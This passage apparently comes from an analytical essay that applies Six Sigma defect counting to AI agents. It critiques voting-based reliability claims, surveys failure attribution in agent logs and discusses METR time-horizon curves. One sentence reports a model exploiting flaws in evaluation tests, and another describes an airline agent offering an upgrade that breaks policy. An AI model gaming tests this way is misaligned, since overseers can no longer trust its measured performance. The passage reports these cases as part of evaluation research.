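### What it would take to show 3.4

Suppose someone did want to demonstrate 3.4 DPMO by running the system. The easiest result to interpret would be a long series of actions with no defects at all. If the true error rate were 3.4 per million, the chance of N actions in a row without a defect would be (1 − 0.0000034)ᴺ. To rule out that rate or a worse one with 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent:

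N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000034) ≈ 881,000

Wheeler's more cautious method gives the 1.4 million mentioned earlier. By the simpler calculation, MAKER's 1,048,575 correct moves would just qualify.

A test of 881,000 actions would cover about 110,000 invoices at eight actions each. Reviewers would also have to check every action with extreme accuracy. If they wrongly marked one correct action in a thousand as a defect, they would report nearly 900 defects in a flawless run. Even if the true defect rate were 1.0 per million, as the formula predicts for 13 independent votes, the system would have only about a 40 percent chance of finishing the test without a defect. A single defect raises the number of actions needed to about 1.4 million.

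It may be possible to estimate rare failures with fewer model calls. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports that a small share of inputs causes most of a model's failures, and describes a method that learns which inputs those are and samples them more heavily. On maths problems generated from templates, this cut the number of model calls by a factor of up to 156 compared with random sampling. An engineer could perhaps do something similar with synthetic invoices, though real ones don't come from templates with known answers.

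Voting helps less if failures concentrate on a few inputs, because the voters will tend to fail on those inputs together.

### When voters make the same mistakes

If one invoice in 20 has a layout that every model misreads, and the models read all the others perfectly, each model is wrong 5 percent of the time, as in the example above. But the votes on each invoice are either all right or all wrong, so 13 votes are no more accurate than one, and the system makes 50,000 errors per million invoices.

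Real voters fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, written ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always wrong together. Patel and colleagues extend their formula to cover it by treating each action as one of two types. With probability ρ, all the voters share the same fate, and they are wrong with probability p. With probability 1 − ρ, they vote independently and reach a wrong majority with probability E, the binomial result. The total is

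error = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × E

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between repeated calls to the same model, 0.18 if the calls use a temperature of 0.7, and 0.08 between models from different companies. (They don't explain how they measured these.) They call 0.08 "well below tolerance thresholds". Putting it into their own formula, with 13 votes that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, gives

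0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.000001 = 0.004001

or about 4,000 defects per million. This is nearly 1,200 times the target. As the last column of the earlier table shows, going from 9 votes to 13 makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones that the voters share.

Patel and colleagues missed this because of a slip in their algebra. They set the formula equal to the target and solved for the largest ρ that would still meet it. The correct solution is

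ρ = (target − E) / (p − E)

"The Six Sigma Agent" instead puts p minus the target in the numerator, which gives 1 − ρ rather than ρ. Its example with 11 votes yields a tolerated correlation of about 0.99, which the paper presents as evidence of "robustness to moderate correlation". That can't be right, because at a correlation of 0.99 the formula gives an error rate of 4.95 percent, practically the same as a single model's.

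With 13 votes, the true limit on the correlation between voters' errors is about 0.00005. With 11 votes, even perfectly independent voters make 5.8 errors per million and miss the target of 3.4, so there is no such limit. Two independent voters who are each wrong 5 percent of the time will both be wrong on about 2,500 actions in a million. A correlation of 0.00005 raises that to about 2,502. No practical test could detect the difference, so nobody could confirm that a set of models was independent enough.

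The all-or-nothing formula is only one way to model shared errors, and it may be too pessimistic. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of language models that make trading calls, points out that the correlation between pairs of voters doesn't determine how often a majority is right. It uses a smoother model, in which each question's difficulty is drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) and voters err independently at any given difficulty. With the same 5 percent error rate and correlation of 0.08, this model gives about 1,900 DPMO for 13 votes, which is half the all-or-nothing figure but still more than 500 times the target.

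More votes would not close the gap, because in the beta model even an unlimited number would leave about 150 errors per million. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a related model of shared errors, that a majority vote's error rate levels off above zero however many models take part.

The figure of 0.08 is optimistic for the system that Patel and colleagues tested, which used only three models. If 13 votes are divided as evenly as possible, the models cast five, four and four, and more than a quarter of the pairs of votes come from the same model. With a correlation of 0.18 for those pairs and 0.08 for the rest, the average is about 0.11.

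### Which votes count as contested

The calculation so far assumes that every action gets 13 votes. The real system starts with five and adds more only if the vote is contested, so its error rate also depends on what counts as contested.

Patel and colleagues are inconsistent about when a vote is settled. Their algorithm accepts any group of matching replies with at least 60 percent of the votes, so three out of five win at once, even if they are wrong. But the text gives a 3–2 split as its example of a contested vote, and in the ticket example a 3–2 split led to four more replies and a 6–3 majority for "Critical". In the invoice example, one agent added up a column incorrectly, and even the resulting 4–1 split led to extra votes.

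The choice matters a great deal. The next table assumes a question with two possible answers and independent errors at 5 percent.

| Matching replies needed to stop at five votes | Actions that need more votes | Wrong answers accepted at five votes, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the algorithm) | none | 1,158 |
| 4 (the text) | 2.3% | 30 |
| 5 (the invoice example) | 22.6% | 0.3 |

With two possible answers, the algorithm as written never collects a sixth vote, so it can do no better than a plain vote of five. The rule in the text is much better, but wrong majorities of four or five would still cause about nine times as many errors as the target allows. Only the strictest rule could meet the target, and only if errors were independent. If wrong answers differed from one another, the first two rules would be safer than the table suggests, since three wrong replies often wouldn't match.

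Patel and colleagues report that about 11 percent of actions needed extra votes: 8 percent for invoices, 12 percent for tickets and 14 percent for contracts. No rule in the table predicts this rate. If a 3–2 split triggers extra votes, the model predicts 2.3 percent. Under the algorithm's rule, if all the correct replies land in one group, the system asks for more votes only when at least three of the five replies are wrong, which happens on at most 0.12 percent of actions.

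One explanation is that the models were wrong more than 5 percent of the time. Each reply would have to be wrong about 12 percent of the time to produce 3–2 splits on 11 percent of actions, and at that rate 13 independent votes would leave about 300 errors per million. Another is that the judge sometimes treated equivalent answers as different, in which case the extra votes were harmless. A third is that a minority of actions were much harder than the rest. The differences between invoices and contracts suggest that difficulty did vary. This alone would produce correlated errors, because every vote on a hard action is more likely to be wrong.

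### How often language models share errors

Patel and colleagues say that voting can't correct a mistake that all the agents share, but they assume such mistakes are rare. Specifically, they assume that when several agents answer a question wrongly, they are no more likely to all give the same wrong answer than if each had picked a wrong answer at random. If the question has four possible answers, the chance that they all give the same wrong one is then at most one in three.

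*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Using more accurate models to vote may therefore make the votes less independent.

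The overlap was greater still in a narrower field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

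Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the correlation that Patel and colleagues' formula takes as an input. Nine models from seven companies classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human readers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, about five times the 0.08 that Patel and colleagues report. Even the lowest correlation among the 36 pairs of models was 0.16.

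Statisticians can convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. Kohli also tried other ways to combine the votes, some of which gave more weight to the more accurate models. These methods recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

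These questions were hard, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" were probably defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The correlation could be much lower for a task like reading a total off an invoice, but it would have to be thousands of times lower than Kohli's to stay under the limit of 0.00005.

In the trading study, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on the same shares on the same days. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models together were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. A majority vote would have been right 64.9 percent of the time if the errors had been independent. The actual figure was 59.9 percent, about the same as for one model alone.

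Easier questions give a better idea of how low the error rate of a vote can go. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, scored panels of five models drawn from a pool of 38, with three matching answers needed to win. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the panels gave wrong answers to 2.2 to 2.4 percent of the questions, or at least 22,000 per million. Some of these may be faults in the answer key, which no panel could overcome. Choosing models whose writing differed in structure reduced wrong answers by about a tenth across ten benchmarks, a real improvement but a small one compared with the reduction needed to get from thousands of errors per million to 3.4.

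### What voting is good for

Voting does remove scattered errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the best-known example, self-consistency, a 2023 method in which a model answers the same question several times by different lines of reasoning and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points with no additional training. Patel and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that repeated samples are nearly independent. The result shows that many errors were scattered at the time, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors were also scattered. The gain from voting also shrinks as models improve.

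Voting works best on questions with many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that if correct replies agree and wrong ones scatter, the right answer can win even when most replies are wrong. As one model is sampled more times, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

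Tieman and Markou tested panels of models on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models seldom arrive at the same wrong one by chance. Per 100 questions, the more diverse panels gave 71 right answers and only 0.2 wrong ones. They left the other 29 or so unanswered because no answer got three votes.

Declining to answer can be much better for an agent than answering wrongly, so a split vote is a useful warning. This may be the most valuable part of Patel and colleagues' design. In the ticket example, disagreement over how severe a security problem was prompted a person to review it. In a 47-page contract, a 2–2–1 split drew attention to an exception that cancelled a limit on liability.

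Agreement among models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Kohli found that when all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent if they had been independent voters. In Tieman and Markou's panels, about one unanimous answer in 20 was wrong, averaged over benchmarks, some of them very hard. A company that sends only contested actions to a person will miss the errors that all the models share.

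Even with correlated errors, the improvement over a single small model is worthwhile. If each action is wrong 5 percent of the time, an eight-action invoice is entirely correct about 66 percent of the time. At 4,000 DPMO, it is correct about 97 percent of the time. Patel and colleagues also claim to cut costs by 80 percent compared with expensive reasoning models. But five votes cost the same as one call to a model five times the price, and they estimate that the extra samples add 18 percent to the cost.

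InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a more modest result for voting than Patel and colleagues do. It tested six methods for making language-model systems more reliable. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records instead of correcting them, so the remaining records were more trustworthy but fewer. The article therefore recommends tracking yield rather than accuracy alone. A DPMO that counts only accepted records would improve whenever the system set aside a difficult one, and the people processing those records by hand would be another hidden factory.

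The test also showed that fixed checks in ordinary code did better than paid models, and that the first stage, extracting the data, limited how many good records the whole system could produce. The resulting advice is to improve extraction before adding checks, and to replace text generation with a fixed lookup wherever a lookup is enough. Several of the invoice agent's eight actions could be replaced this way, including the sum that one of its five voters got wrong.

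## Counting steps and faults in recorded agent runs

The Lyzr researchers designed their system around small actions that each have one right answer. Most agents produce a much less orderly log of messages, tool calls and results, with no mistakes marked. To calculate DPMO from such a log, someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity and then identify the defects.

### Tool calls, messages or tokens

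Suppose one run in ten contains a fault that ruins it, and a typical run has 50 tool calls, 500 messages and 50,000 tokens. The DPMO depends on which of these counts as an opportunity:

| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities per run | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1 | 100,000 | 2.8 |
| Each tool call | 50 | 2,000 | 4.4 |
| Each message | 500 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Each token | 50,000 | 2 | 6.1 |

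The last row beats Six Sigma, and a tenth of the runs still fail.

Circuit-board makers could also inflate their opportunity counts, but a board's design fixes the number of solder joints, whereas the number of steps in an agent's log depends on how the agent behaves. If a new version writes twice as much text and fails just as often per task, its DPMO per token halves. If another version does the same job with the same number of faults but in 25 tool calls instead of 50, its DPMO per call doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, even though it is quicker and no less reliable.

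Counting tokens as opportunities would also make it very easy for an agent to appear to meet six sigma. The defect-free test in the previous section takes about 881,000 opportunities, which is only 18 runs of 50,000 tokens. An agent that fails one run in ten has a 15 percent chance of completing 18 runs without a failure.

Researchers who count steps don't all define a step the same way. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as one action by one component of the system. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) also counts the environment's responses as steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) compares eight methods of finding errors in logs, and had to convert every method's answers to a common numbering before scoring them.

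### One decisive error per failed run

Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs, is the usual starting point for finding faults in agent logs. The runs come from teams of GPT-4o agents working on general assistant tasks. Software assembled the teams in 126 runs, and people designed the team in the other 58. Expert annotators read each log and named the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

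An error is decisive if correcting that one action would have turned the failure into a success, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it done properly. If several errors qualify, only the earliest counts. Annotators judge this by reading the log, without rerunning anything.

Deng and colleagues describe one of these runs, in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. Another compared the rankings at step 16 and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, and the wrong answer at step 19 only repeats it.

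This definition is useful for debugging, but it makes DPMO almost pointless. Every failed run has exactly one decisive error, so

DPMO = 1,000,000 × share of runs that fail / average steps per run

The number of decisive errors per million steps can be calculated from the failure rate and the average run length, without reading the logs. In Who&When, the runs by hand-designed teams average 51.6 steps and the others average 8.7. Since every run failed and each failed run counts as one decisive error, the two groups have about 19,400 and 115,000 decisive errors per million steps. The nearly sixfold difference is due entirely to run length.

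Finding the step where a run went wrong matters for calculating separate rates for each agent or kind of work, and language models are still unreliable at it. Deng and colleagues reran the three methods that came with Who&When, using newer models. One method shows the model the whole log at once, another goes through it step by step, and the third repeatedly halves the stretch of log that contains the error. The best accuracy was 64 percent for naming the agent and 38 percent for the exact step. Deng and colleagues' own method links each step to the later steps that used its output, then traces the effects of suspicious steps along those links. It reached 72 percent for the agent and 53 percent for the step.

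Some newer work replaces the annotators' judgement with an experiment. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the dataset keeps only runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure, so the cause is known. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step 80 percent of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs out of its tests because models already get nearly all of them right. But one inserted error in otherwise successful work is probably much easier to find than the cause of an ordinary failure, which tends to be surrounded by other mistakes. For ordinary logs, 53 percent is a better estimate of accuracy, and accuracy falls further on long ones. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, the best method Qi and colleagues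 tested found the decisive step 24 percent of the time.

People also have trouble finding the fault in long runs. Qi and colleagues gave each of 110 failed coding runs to three annotators, along with details of the failing tests and suggestions from three language models. On 24 of the runs, no two annotators chose the same step. The published dataset leaves those runs out, so its agreement rate is higher than an engineer should expect on new logs.

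*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching for a single cause is a mistake. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs, and their choices differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. When two disagreed, often neither was wrong. In one example, one expert thought the agents should have begun by searching the web, while another thought it was fine to begin by writing code, so they blamed different steps. The paper also argues that models looked nearly random on Who&When largely because it accepts only one answer. That may explain part of the poor performance, but if more than one answer is acceptable, a defect count depends on which expert read the log.

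Finding the cause of a failure also depends on what the log records. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. On their own set of 220 failed runs, complete records raised the accuracy of finding the faulty step from 17 to 30 percent.

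Some failures aren't the agent's fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, list the usual causes of such failures in coding benchmarks: ambiguous instructions, tests that pass or fail unpredictably, and broken environments. An automatic count would attribute all of these to the agent. Using several language models as judges may not solve the problem, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that they can disagree about the cause even with identical inputs and definitions.

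### Wrong steps that the agent put right

A factory would count every defect, whether or not it ruined the product. Qi and colleagues similarly counted the wrong steps in 50 failed runs, which contained 1,373 steps in total. Three annotators checked every step, and a step counted as wrong only if all three marked it and cited evidence from the log. They found 381 wrong steps, an average of 7.6 per run.

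Fifty of these were the decisive errors. The agents later corrected 205 of the other 331. Another 104 remained uncorrected and affected later work. The last 22 also remained uncorrected but did no harm. For example, one agent miscounted four search results as two but never used the number.

| What counts as a defect | Defects | DPMO |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong step | 381 | 277,000 |
| Wrong steps that the agent never corrected | 176 | 128,000 |
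| Uncorrected wrong steps that affected later work | 154 | 112,000 |
| Decisive errors | 50 | 36,400 |

Every row uses the same logs and denominator, but the highest rate is 7.6 times the lowest. Each rate is defensible. A manager concerned about the hidden factory would want the top row, and a customer who cares only about results would prefer the bottom one.

The numbers are also less exact than they look. The annotators' agreement on which steps were wrong was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so requiring only two votes out of three would have raised the error count. Agreement on what became of each error was lower, at 0.38. Qi and colleagues say they kept these labels only when all three annotators agreed, yet the three groups of labelled errors add up to all 331, which is impossible with so much disagreement. The annotators presumably settled some cases afterwards.

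All 50 runs failed, so none of these figures is the agent's overall DPMO. If nine runs in ten succeed and are about as long as the failures, the DPMO for decisive errors falls from 36,400 to 3,640. The other rows can't be converted this way because successful runs also contain mistakes, which nobody annotated.

Qi and colleagues describe a run in which a single error led to several more. An airline customer wanted to change two flights and perhaps upgrade to business class, for no more than $200. The agent changed the flights. Upgrading both would have cost $408, so the customer asked about upgrading only the outbound flight. The airline requires the same cabin on every flight in a reservation, but at step 25 the agent offered the partial upgrade for $152. When the agent tried to book the upgrade, the payment failed. It assumed the payment method was the problem, tried one method after another,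 and finally transferred the customer to a human.

Qi and colleagues' software flagged 15 wrong steps in this 49-step run. It grouped them into nine separate errors, since some steps only repeated an earlier mistake, and kept four of the nine as possible causes of the failure. From these it chose the offer at step 25, the same step the human annotators had chosen. The run has about 306,000 defects per million steps if every flagged step counts as a defect, 184,000 if each separate error counts once, 82,000 if only the four possible causes count, and 20,000 if only the offer at step 25 counts.

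The denominator is doubtful here as well. All 15 flagged steps have odd numbers, most likely because the even-numbered steps are the customer's messages and the booking system's replies. If so, the agent had only about 24 chances to make an error, and each of these rates should be roughly twice as high.

A correction can also come too late to help. In one earlier error, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its sums, which threw off several later estimates. Qi and colleagues treat this error as corrected but still keep it as a possible cause, as they do whenever a correction takes more than half the run. A cut-off of 40 percent would be just as reasonable and would give a different count.

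### Detours and missing steps

Other mistakes are hard to assign to any step. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the faults in 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems. Six experts read 150 of the runs, each spending more than 20 hours, and drew up a list of 14 types of failure. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them. A language model labelled the full set. It missed about a quarter of the faults the experts had marked, and about a sixth of the faults it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

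The 14 types fall into three groups. Problems with the design of the system account for 44 percent of the faults, poor coordination between agents for 32 percent, and poor checking of the work for 24 percent. (The shares of the 14 types add up to 100 percent, so they describe the mix of faults, not the proportion of runs affected.)

The labels apply to whole runs, so there is no count of faulty steps to divide by the number of steps. For many of the types, it isn't clear which steps would count as faulty. Cemri and colleagues trace many of the design faults to decisions made before the run began, such as how to divide the roles among the agents. In one case, they asked ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company, for a word game without a fixed list of words, and it still produced a game with a fixed list. The programming agent wrote the list, but giving the agents clearer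 roles improved ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percent with the same model and the same request. A defect count would record the fixed list as the agents' error, even though it was partly their designers' mistake.

The most common of the 14 types, at 15.7 percent, is the unnecessary repetition of a step. Repetition is often harmless. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same classification to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. They found repetition in more than 90 percent of the successful runs by one model, Kimi-K2. An engineer would probably have done the same, since checking a measurement several times shows whether a system is recovering. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps at a rate of 71 percent when it succeeded and 59 percent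 when it failed. Sebin and colleagues suggest that it sometimes failed because it did not repeat itself enough. If repetition counted as a defect, an agent could improve its DPMO by checking less, even if it failed more often as a result.

Checking an answer badly looks like a much better candidate for a defect. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found this fault in 66 percent of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones. But with a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, it also appeared in half of the successful runs. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure and later list it among the faults agents can recover from. Both descriptions seem true, so the type of fault alone doesn't determine whether it should count as a defect.

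Missing steps are the hardest faults to count because a log has no entry for something the agent never did. If an agent doesn't test its program, the skipped test is left out of the denominator and adds no fault to the numerator. In Cemri and colleagues' data, missing or incomplete checks make up 8.2 percent of the faults, failures to ask for clarification 6.8 percent, and failures to pass on information just under 1 percent. Excluding both these omissions and repetition would remove nearly a third of all faults.

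ChatDev once wrote a chess program that compiled and passed its review but hadn't been tested against the rules of chess. The faulty step might be the programming or the review, or there might be none, because the design didn't include the right test. Adding a check of the program's overall purpose improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percent, which suggests that the missing test was a real fault, wherever it is recorded.

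Researchers usually assign an omission to a step that did happen. In Qi and colleagues' coding runs, 9.3 percent of the decisive errors were failures to check the work, presumably recorded at the step where the agent submitted it. When one agent makes a mistake and a second agent, whose job is to catch such mistakes, misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under the usual definition of a decisive error, the first agent would be at fault. The total number of defects is the same under either rule, but the defect counts toward a different agent's rate.

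The study of heart patients and beta blockers could count omissions because its researchers knew which patients should have received the drug. An evaluator of agents similarly needs a list of what should happen, written before the run starts.

### Counting effects instead of steps

A list written before the run could also set the number of opportunities. The evaluator lists every change the task should make outside the agent's own workspace, such as a payment, a message or a new booking, with a way to check each one. Each required change is one opportunity. It counts as a defect if it never happens or if it fails its check when it takes effect. A change that breaks a rule, such as a second payment of the same invoice, adds a defect without adding an opportunity.

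Under this rule, a mistake in a draft doesn't count as a defect if the agent corrects it before sending the message, but a wrong payment does, even if the agent gets the money back. Reading the same file five times changes nothing, so it adds neither defects nor opportunities. If a task requires the agent to ask a manager for approval, the request counts as an opportunity, and skipping it is a defect.

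If the tasks in the opening example each require four such changes, and one run in ten gets one of them wrong, the rate is 25,000 DPMO, however many tokens or tool calls the agent uses. Two agents that attempt the same tasks have the same number of opportunities, so neither can improve its rate by adding steps to the log. Comparing rates across different tasks would still be risky, because changing a flight may be much harder than sending a receipt.

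The rule leaves out a lot. The airline agent's repeated attempts to pay changed nothing, so they wouldn't count, although they wasted the customer's time. The first attempt failed only because the customer's gift card didn't have enough money on it. With more money on the card, the upgrade might well have gone through at a price far over the customer's budget. A count of effects would leave out this mistake only because the agent was lucky. It would also miss an agent that opened confidential files it had no reason to read, and it would give a misspelt receipt the same weight as a payment to the wrong person.

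Counting opportunities by an agent's effects on the outside world works poorly for tasks that end in an answer. The agents comparing film rankings affected the outside world only by reporting a number, so the run has one opportunity and the defects per million opportunities (DPMO) is the failure rate multiplied by a million. The same is true of most questions in Who&When. Advice, research summaries and other work with no agreed way to check it can't be counted at all.

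With only four opportunities per run, the defect-free test for six sigma would take about 220,000 runs, instead of the 18 that were enough when every token counted as an opportunity.

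## Software tasks measured by human working time

An evaluator can count an agent's effects only if someone can list them in advance, and nobody can do that for much software work. An engineer who asks an agent why a program is slow doesn't know which files will need changing. Counting steps doesn't help either, because the count depends on how the agent works. METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures such tasks by the time a skilled person needs to finish them.

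METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gets these times. Engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

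METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent probability of success.

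A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. Nor do a thousand one-hour maths problems make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. (Rolled throughput yield would treat the thousand problems as one long job if they all had to be right.)

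### The horizons of 2026

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its adjusted figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50 percent horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR's task suite has few very long tasks and many of those have only estimated times.

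METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts, so a horizon needs a definition of failure, just as DPMO needs a definition of a defect.

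METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal (2026) relays a report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The models did worse where no program could check the answer. For example, METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

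Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. It also warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Estimating the horizon for that success rate from the 50 percent horizon requires a theory of how success falls as tasks get longer.

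### A half-life for agents

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest theory available. Each minute of human work carries the same chance of failure, however much of the task the agent has already done. In the language of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the agent has a constant hazard rate. Its success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon T as the half-life:

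P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

Ord's rationale was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole. The yield formula follows the same logic, but Ord's version doesn't require anyone to define where each subtask begins and ends. It also explains why an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has only a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

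A horizon can now yield a DPMO, but somebody still has to choose the opportunity. For a model with a ten-hour horizon, the choices look like this:

| What counts as one opportunity | Opportunities in ten hours | DPMO |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of human work | 10 | 67,000 |
| A minute | 600 | 1,155 |
| A second | 36,000 | 19 |
| 0.18 seconds | 204,000 | 3.4 |

So the model reaches six sigma if the evaluator cuts the work finely enough.

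The more useful question is how long a task can be if it has to succeed with probability p. Setting the formula equal to p and solving for t gives

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 99 percent success, the ratio of logarithms is 0.01005 / 0.6931, or about 1/69. A model with a ten-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 8 minutes 42 seconds. A failure rate of 3.4 per million would limit it to tasks that take a person about 0.2 seconds.

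Ord offered the constant rate as a starting assumption and noted that it fitted human performance badly. The people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would reduce their success to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. People may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the curve may have mixed strong engineers with weak ones, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

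### Letting the hazard change

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to rise or fall. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, it is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If the shape value k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard grows with time if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and shrinks if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, most of them around 0.6. At 0.6, the hazard eight hours into a task is less than half the hazard after one hour.

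In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since adding a parameter to a curve nearly always improves the fit. He also noted that newer models had a lower hazard at every point, but that k, and so the shape of the curve, had hardly changed over the years.

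The change helps with long tasks. At twice the horizon, (t/T)^k is 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the chance of success is 2^(−1.52), which is 35 percent instead of 25. On short tasks it hurts, because a hazard that falls later has to start higher if the agent is to reach the same 50 percent horizon. The 99 percent horizon becomes

T × 0.0145^(1/0.6) ≈ T / 1,160

For a model with a ten-hour horizon, the two curves compare as follows:

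| Success required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes 42 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 99.99966% (six sigma) | 0.18 seconds | 0.00005 seconds |

Growing horizons would eventually close these gaps. Newsroom America reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles every four months. If all horizons grow at that rate and the hazard is constant, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50 percent horizon does. If k is 0.6, the lag is nearly three and a half years.

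METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which gives a rough check on the 80 percent row. Ord quotes METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) quotes those for GPT-5 in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from METR | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
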